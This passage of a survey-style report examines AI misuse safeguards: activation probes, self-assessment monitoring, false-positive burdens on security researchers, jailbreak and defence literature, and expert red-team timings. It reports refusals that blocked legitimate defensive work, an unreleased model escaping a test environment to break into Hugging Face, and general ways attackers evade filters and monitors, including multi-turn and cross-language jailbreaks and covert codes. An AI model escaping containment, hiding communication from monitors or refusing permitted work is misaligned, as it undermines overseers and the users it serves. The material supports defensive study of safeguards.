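| Plain requests for attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests disguised by a language model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

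The probe interfered less with harmless security work than Flash did, but it missed about twice as many of the disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Training was also expensive, because the probes had to handle prompts of up to a million tokens, and training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team avoided most of this expense by designing a probe that scores a prompt by its highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. A short harmful passage then stands out even in a very long prompt, so the team could train the probe on short prompts alone.

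In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), Reflection AI, a developer of open models, measured how much a probe slows a server. It attached a probe with about 350,000 parameters to a model running on four graphics processors for 64 simultaneous users. The server held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

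Running the probe on a fifth processor reduced output by only 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But this used 25% more processors, so output per processor fell by about 20%. A large provider might recover much of this loss by having one processor score the output of several servers. Counting arithmetic operations alone underestimates the overhead, because moving activations between processors and holding back tokens also take time.

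In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the share that succeeded without detection from 8.3% to 0.6%. The attacking program made those attacks without feedback from the probe, so the result does not show how well the probe would resist an adaptive attacker.

OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the conversations the first one selects. They give no cost or refusal rate for this system, so it can't be compared with the others on either measure.

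### Letting the model assess its own conversation

Some systems check for misuse after the model has answered instead of blocking the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence reason.

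The method takes little extra computation because the server has already processed the conversation. For every token, each attention layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to draw on earlier text when it processes later tokens. Servers keep these lists in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model does not have to reprocess all the earlier text before writing each new token.

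Suppose a conversation has 20,000 tokens, the added instruction has 50 and the assessment has 60. A separate monitor would have to process all 20,000 tokens, while Claude would process only the 110 new ones because the rest are cached. Even if Claude needed ten times as much computation per token, self-assessment would take about 5.5% of the monitor's computation. The saving is smaller for short conversations and disappears if the server has cleared the cache.

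On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't account for misuse that both systems missed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

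A filter that refused 1% of harmless conversations would refuse 20 times as many as Anthropic's production filter flags. The same rate is tolerable for a monitor because users still receive their answers, but reviewers have to check the false alarms. In a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day, spending two minutes on each false alarm would take more than 3,300 hours a day, so the priority scores are essential.

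O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a jailbreak that has made a model cooperate may also distort that model's judgement of the conversation. A small separate classifier interprets the conversation less well, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. O'Shei does not test this argument, but it is a good reason not to rely on self-assessment alone. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

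Monitoring also reduces privacy. Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, but Anthropic has agreed not to retain some business customers' conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began a public beta of a system that looks for this kind of misuse while these customers' conversations stay in their own cloud storage.

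### Who receives the false positives

An average refusal rate can hide a heavy burden on a small group. If a share $s$ of harmless requests comes from security professionals, the overall false positive rate is

$$f=s\,f_{\text{security}}+(1-s)\,f_{\text{other}}$$

Google's probe wrongly flags 6.7% of harmless security questions and 0.7% of ordinary prompts. If 1% of harmless requests concern security, the overall rate of wrongful flags is 0.76%. Halving the wrongful flags on security questions would lower that rate only to 0.73%. Someone who watched only the overall rate would hardly notice the change, though it would matter a great deal to security professionals.

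Google built this priority into its choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates $E_i$ on different sets of prompts:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_iE_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ was 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as security questions. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as 25 extra points on the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues explain this choice openly, and it makes commercial sense because ordinary prompts are far more common. By design, however, more of the errors affect security professionals.

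Reflection AI's probe shows a similar gap. At its stricter setting for false positives, it flagged 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and 2.0% of 750 harmless security requests. At the looser setting, it flagged 0.56% and 5.7%. A coding session can contain many requests, so the gap per request is probably wider. But the security requests came from a test designed to provoke false refusals, so a typical analyst's questions may trigger the probe less often.

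Chemists and biologists are in a similar position with Anthropic's filter. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In the extreme case, if scientists sent 1% of requests and received all the refusals, an average refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a 5% rate for them. A chemist who asked 20 questions a day would then be refused about once a day.

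The filters mostly affect defenders, the people they are meant to protect. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, write that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. They also found that attackers have alternatives. On 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model.

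### Complaints from defenders

A refusal can do the most harm during an emergency. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Few other organisations could have switched as easily, because hosting such models is Hugging Face's business.

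*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by the software engineer techtipsy, describes a smaller case. Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but a safeguard stopped it while it was making the one-line fix. The engineer eventually fixed the flaw with GLM-5.3.

These accounts show that wrongful refusals can delay urgent work and push customers towards less restricted models. They cannot show how often this happens, because people rarely write about requests that succeed. Both writers also argue strongly against the restrictions. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse, which would let them compare refusal rates between models.

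### Identity checks and waiting times

Providers can reduce the burden on professionals by verifying who they are and relaxing the filter for them, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program. According to techtipsy, applicants must supply an identity document, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, and Anthropic may still reject them.

The refusal rate does not include any of these burdens, which affect some users more than others. A security company might wait three days once and then use the model thousands of times, so the delay per request is negligible. A developer who needs a single one-line fix would wait far longer than the fix takes. A company that handles confidential client data may be unable to accept the retention terms. Someone who decides not to apply no longer generates refusals, so the measured rate may even fall.

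Verification also helps, because a document is better evidence of someone's profession than a claim in a prompt. To judge whether verification is worthwhile, one would need to know how long applicants wait, how many Anthropic rejects, how many give up, and how much less often the filter refuses requests from approved applicants.

### What developers' figures leave out

Some safeguards weaken the model's answer instead of refusing the request. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's documentation for the model, which describes measures that "limit Claude’s effectiveness" on work such as designing infrastructure to train frontier language models. The essay argues that no clear line separates this work from other AI research, including much safety research. Refusal counts would not include these weakened answers, and neither would complaints about safeguards, since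 a user may blame the question or the model for a worse answer.

A filter's statistics also cover only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people with access generated some 133 million exchanges. In the competition to break the early prototype, a software error caused a smaller gap in protection by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

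Developers often test a filter on synthetic data before deploying it, and these tests can show fewer errors than real use. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a classifier that detected 94.8% of synthetic questions about nuclear weapons with no false positives. Real users write in more varied ways than a model asked to imitate them, so the classifier may still block legitimate questions from nuclear engineers.

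Production traffic is realistic, but nobody knows the correct label for every conversation. Attacks that a filter misses look like ordinary use, so a developer can count refusals exactly without knowing how many attacks got through. When developers pay people to attack a system, they know which conversations are attacks, but too few attacks succeed to compare good filters precisely. Independent researchers could run more tests and check the developers' labels, but *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* notes that its researchers have no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems.

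## Literature surveys and why attacks outnumber effective defences

Whether attacks outnumber defences depends on what one counts. In their May 2026 survey of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues list 34 attack methods and 20 defences, and conclude that defensive work lags far behind. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues found 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences by mid-August. Embodied agents are robots, vehicles and other machines that a language model or similar system helps control.

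### What the surveys count

| Survey | What is counted | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Named methods | 34 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Types of method | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | All records | 58 | 61 | 0.95 |
| Liu and colleagues | Core records only | 50 | 36 | 1.4 |

Xu and colleagues list methods they consider representative, so their ratio of attacks to defences partly reflects what they chose to include. Many of the attacks are also similar, and 23 of the 34 fall into three types. Nine search for a prompt using signals from the model, such as token probabilities, eight frame the request in a way that a person designed, and six have another language model write the prompt. Attacks of the same type often exploit the same weakness, so the list contains far fewer than 34 separate weaknesses. Counting types instead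 of methods narrows the gap between attacks and defences, although other researchers might draw the categories differently.

In the embodied-agent survey, attacks outnumber defences by 50 to 36 among the core records, which directly concern machines controlled by generative models. The overall totals are nearly equal because the defence count includes 22 records from neighbouring work, such as autonomous driving, while the attack count includes only three. A defence designed for a car may need much more work before it protects a household robot.

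Research on attacks and research on defences also focus on different parts of a system. Liu and colleagues identify twelve points where an attacker could enter an embodied agent. Attack research concentrates on the agent's perception and on the interface that turns plans into actions, while defences mostly check actions shortly before or during execution. Checking actions makes sense because an attack that enters elsewhere usually has to change an action to do physical harm. But researchers have paid little attention to long-term memory, networking or messages between agents. Liu and colleagues warn that their counts measure research attention, not the probability of an attack.

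### Counting only effective defences

A survey counts a defence once someone has published it, even if someone else later breaks it. A more useful count would include only effective defences, those that survive adaptive tests at an acceptable cost. For an attacker who can make $B$ attempts, a defence $d$ is effective if

$$\alpha_d(B)\le a\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{cost}_d\le c$$

where $\alpha_d(B)$ is the success rate of the best adaptive attack anyone has found within that budget. The operator chooses the limits $a$ and $c$.

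Many published defences fail against adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. CaMeL resists attacks much better, but with most models it reduces the number of completed tasks by more than many users would accept. A field can therefore have 61 papers on defences and very few effective defences. The number of effective defences also depends on how many attempts the operator expects an attacker to make.

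Attacks need the same scrutiny, because old ones can stop working on newer models. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models. Twelve succeeded at least 10% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, but only six did against o1-mini, from 2024.

### One success is enough

Xu and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to a difference in the two tasks. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to anticipate a wide and changing range of attacks. Average success rates hide this difference, because a sensible attacker uses whichever attack works best:

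| Model | Average success of 13 attacks | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 17% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 64% |

A defence that works well on average can still be weak against particular attacks. On Mistral, Hidden State Guard prevented at least 96% of successes for 11 of the 13 attacks, but only 32% for an attack spread over several turns of conversation and 20% for one that uses other languages. The average is 88%, yet someone using the multi-turn attack would still succeed about half the time.

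OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for this. In its test of multi-turn jailbreaks, the attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The test therefore becomes harder as $n$ grows, even for a model that rarely fails.

Attackers have less of an advantage when they need more than one harmful answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards, explains that universal jailbreaks matter because many harmful projects take a long series of exchanges with a model. If an attacker needs 20 exchanges and a monitor has a 10% chance of noticing each one, only about 12% of such attackers would finish unnoticed. The defender needs to catch only one exchange, provided that someone acts on the alarm. A prompt injection that sends a password to a stranger,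 however, still needs to succeed only once.

### Limits that attackers do not share

A defence has to keep a product helpful, fast and affordable for honest users, while a failed attack uses up only the attacker's own time and money. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the most token-intensive of the 13 attacks used about 444,000 tokens per harmful goal. Llama Guard added about 636 tokens to each request, or about 6.4 billion a day for a service with 10 million daily requests. That is enough tokens to run the most token-intensive attack more than 14,000 times.

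Defenders also tend to need more access to the model than attackers do. Of the 34 listed attacks, 28 work by sending prompts and reading the answers, though for three of these the attacker also needs a substitute model to practise on. Xu and colleagues classify 12 of the 20 defences as needing full access to the model. A company that rents a model from its developer cannot use those defences itself.

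Defences for robots must work faster than those for chatbots. Liu and colleagues note that runtime defences have very little time to act, and that a small error in one movement can change what the robot sees next and grow over many steps. A careful check by a large model could finish too late to prevent a collision.

Safeguards can also delay a product or limit who may use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security. A refusal rate measured on ordinary chat would not capture any of these losses.

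### Harm is hard to specify

A defence needs a rule, or at least a set of examples, that separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, suggests that telling them apart may be easier in subjects with few harmless applications. Security research requests are difficult to classify because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things.

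OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes advice from outside security experts on which security work the model should help with. They thought many kinds of research into software flaws should remain available if the work concerns the user's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory. But a model usually cannot check who owns a system. The experts also wanted some advanced work restricted to verified defenders, so the same request could be acceptable from one person and not from another.

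Even developers' own tests can count permitted responses as violations. GPT-5.5 scored 87% on a test of whether it avoids hateful content, down from 94% for the previous model. OpenAI investigated and found that the test had penalised the model for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. A filter trained on the same labels would block legitimate requests from translators, journalists and content moderators.

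### Attacks are quicker to demonstrate than defences are to validate

A researcher can demonstrate an attack with one model and a few harmful answers. On Llama 3 8B, the 13 attacks averaged between 10 seconds and 11 minutes per goal. Even the slowest could attempt 100 goals in less than 19 hours.

Anyone who presents a defence has to show that many attacks fail against it and that ordinary requests still succeed. To compare five defences, Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on two models, for a total of 130 combinations, and also tested accuracy and overhead. They did not redesign the attacks for each defence, so an adaptive evaluation would have taken even more work. Coalson and Hong used more than 4,000 hours of processor time just to generate test attacks for their research on fail-closed alignment.

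This difference in effort probably affects what researchers publish. Of the 2025 methods in the two lists, eight are attacks and two are defences, but the numbers are too small and the selection too loose to establish a trend. A published attack can also save defenders work by giving them something to test against.

Defences need more validation as new models appear. Xu and colleagues judge 10 of the 20 defences to be specific to one model, so these need rebuilding and retesting for each new one. Their survey appeared in May 2026, but all ten models in its main comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and then to GPT-6 Astra.

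Testing of GPT-5.5 shows how this pace can leave a defence unconfirmed. AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version before the system card appeared. Other outside testers had also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious ones it had verified. This is evidence that the new safeguards block known attacks, but not that they would resist AISI's testers if they adapted their attacks.

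A filter can also become less effective when the model it guards improves. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker and a capable model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker monitor does not understand. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters that use little computation describes an extreme case of this problem.

### Measurements missing from evaluations

Xu and colleagues compared their work with 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks. They write that 20 of these judged attacks by success rate alone, although their comparison table shows only 18 that did. On either count, most did not report how much an attack costs or whether it works on other models.

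Evaluations of defences have a more serious gap. According to the same table, 14 of the 28 works measured how well defences reduce attack success. Of these 14, five also measured whether the model remained useful, four measured overhead, and only three measured both. The other 11 could not show that a defence was effective in the sense used here, because each omitted at least one of these two measurements.

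These figures describe only comparative work, but some of the original papers on individual defences omit the same things. Deep and colleagues, for example, do not report how many answers were wrongly blocked. Reports that leave out a drawback make a defence look better than it is and lead readers to overestimate how many defences are effective.

Missing measurements can exaggerate attacks too. None of the 28 works tested how consistently an attack succeeds when repeated. Xu and colleagues tested this by generating ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions and calculating the standard deviation of the results, which is 0 if every attempt has the same result and 0.5 if half succeed. ReNeLLM, the attack with the highest average success, scored 0.44, so its odds of success on a given question were often close to even. This matters little to an attacker who can try several times, but a researcher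 who reports one lucky success may make an attack seem more dependable than it is.

### How long skilled testers need

The best evidence that defences are improving comes from the time it takes experts to break them. AISI's testers try to find a universal jailbreak that makes a protected system answer harmful requests almost as accurately as an unprotected one. They have succeeded with every system they have tested, but the time they needed varied enormously:

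| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | more than 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One system, other harmful requests compared with biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The 40-fold increase in the first row is the institute's best-known figure. A publicly known attack worked on the older system, but the newer one required a new attack. The figure compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it is not an industry average. Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on the testers' skill and tools, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts.

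The improvement seems to come mainly from money and effort. Companies added filters, trained models to reason about safety rules, and fixed universal jailbreaks soon after someone found them. Better general ability contributed much less. When AISI compared models in a public competition, their scores on a difficult science exam accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. This is evidence that an inherently easier task is not the only reason attackers lead. Some of the gap exists because companies have spent less on protecting other subjects than on biology.

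In the April 2026 test of GPT-5.5, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak for cyberattack requests. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the shorter time does not mean that progress stopped. Six hours would be a considerable improvement if cyber requests had earlier been among those that took about 10 minutes, but AISI has not published a comparable series of tests that would show this.

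Human hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. The UK AI Security Institute introduced one automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February 2026. Once researchers have built such a tool, they can use it on another system with less expert labour, though they still need computing power and access. According to Davies, attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress.

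OpenAI's own tests suggest that defences continued to improve during 2026. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against the older model and about 330 against Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests.

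These results probably overstate the improvement against outside attackers. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model against prompt injection and to test it. It also built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to break earlier models, which makes those models look worse. However, Astra also improved on the jailbreak tests that used attackers OpenAI had kept out of training.

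### Slowing attackers down

Providers can also make repeated attempts harder. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds in its cyber monitoring. It may then block more of the account's requests, restrict access to advanced features, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the account. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

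If a provider banned each account after 50 failed attacks, an attacker who needed 330 attempts would need about seven accounts. Buying or creating them might be easy for a criminal group but too much trouble for a casual attacker. OpenAI does not report how many attackers its bans stop or how quickly they return. It calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" and acknowledges that its monitors may flag valuable defensive work.

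None of these measures works once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer no longer controls the copy. AISI has seen much less progress in protecting such models.

For closed models, a defence that eventually fails can still be useful if it gives others time to prepare. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer", when software companies might fix flaws or governments might strengthen their response before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The speed at which open-weight models catch up limits the buffer. In December 2025, AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind closed models.
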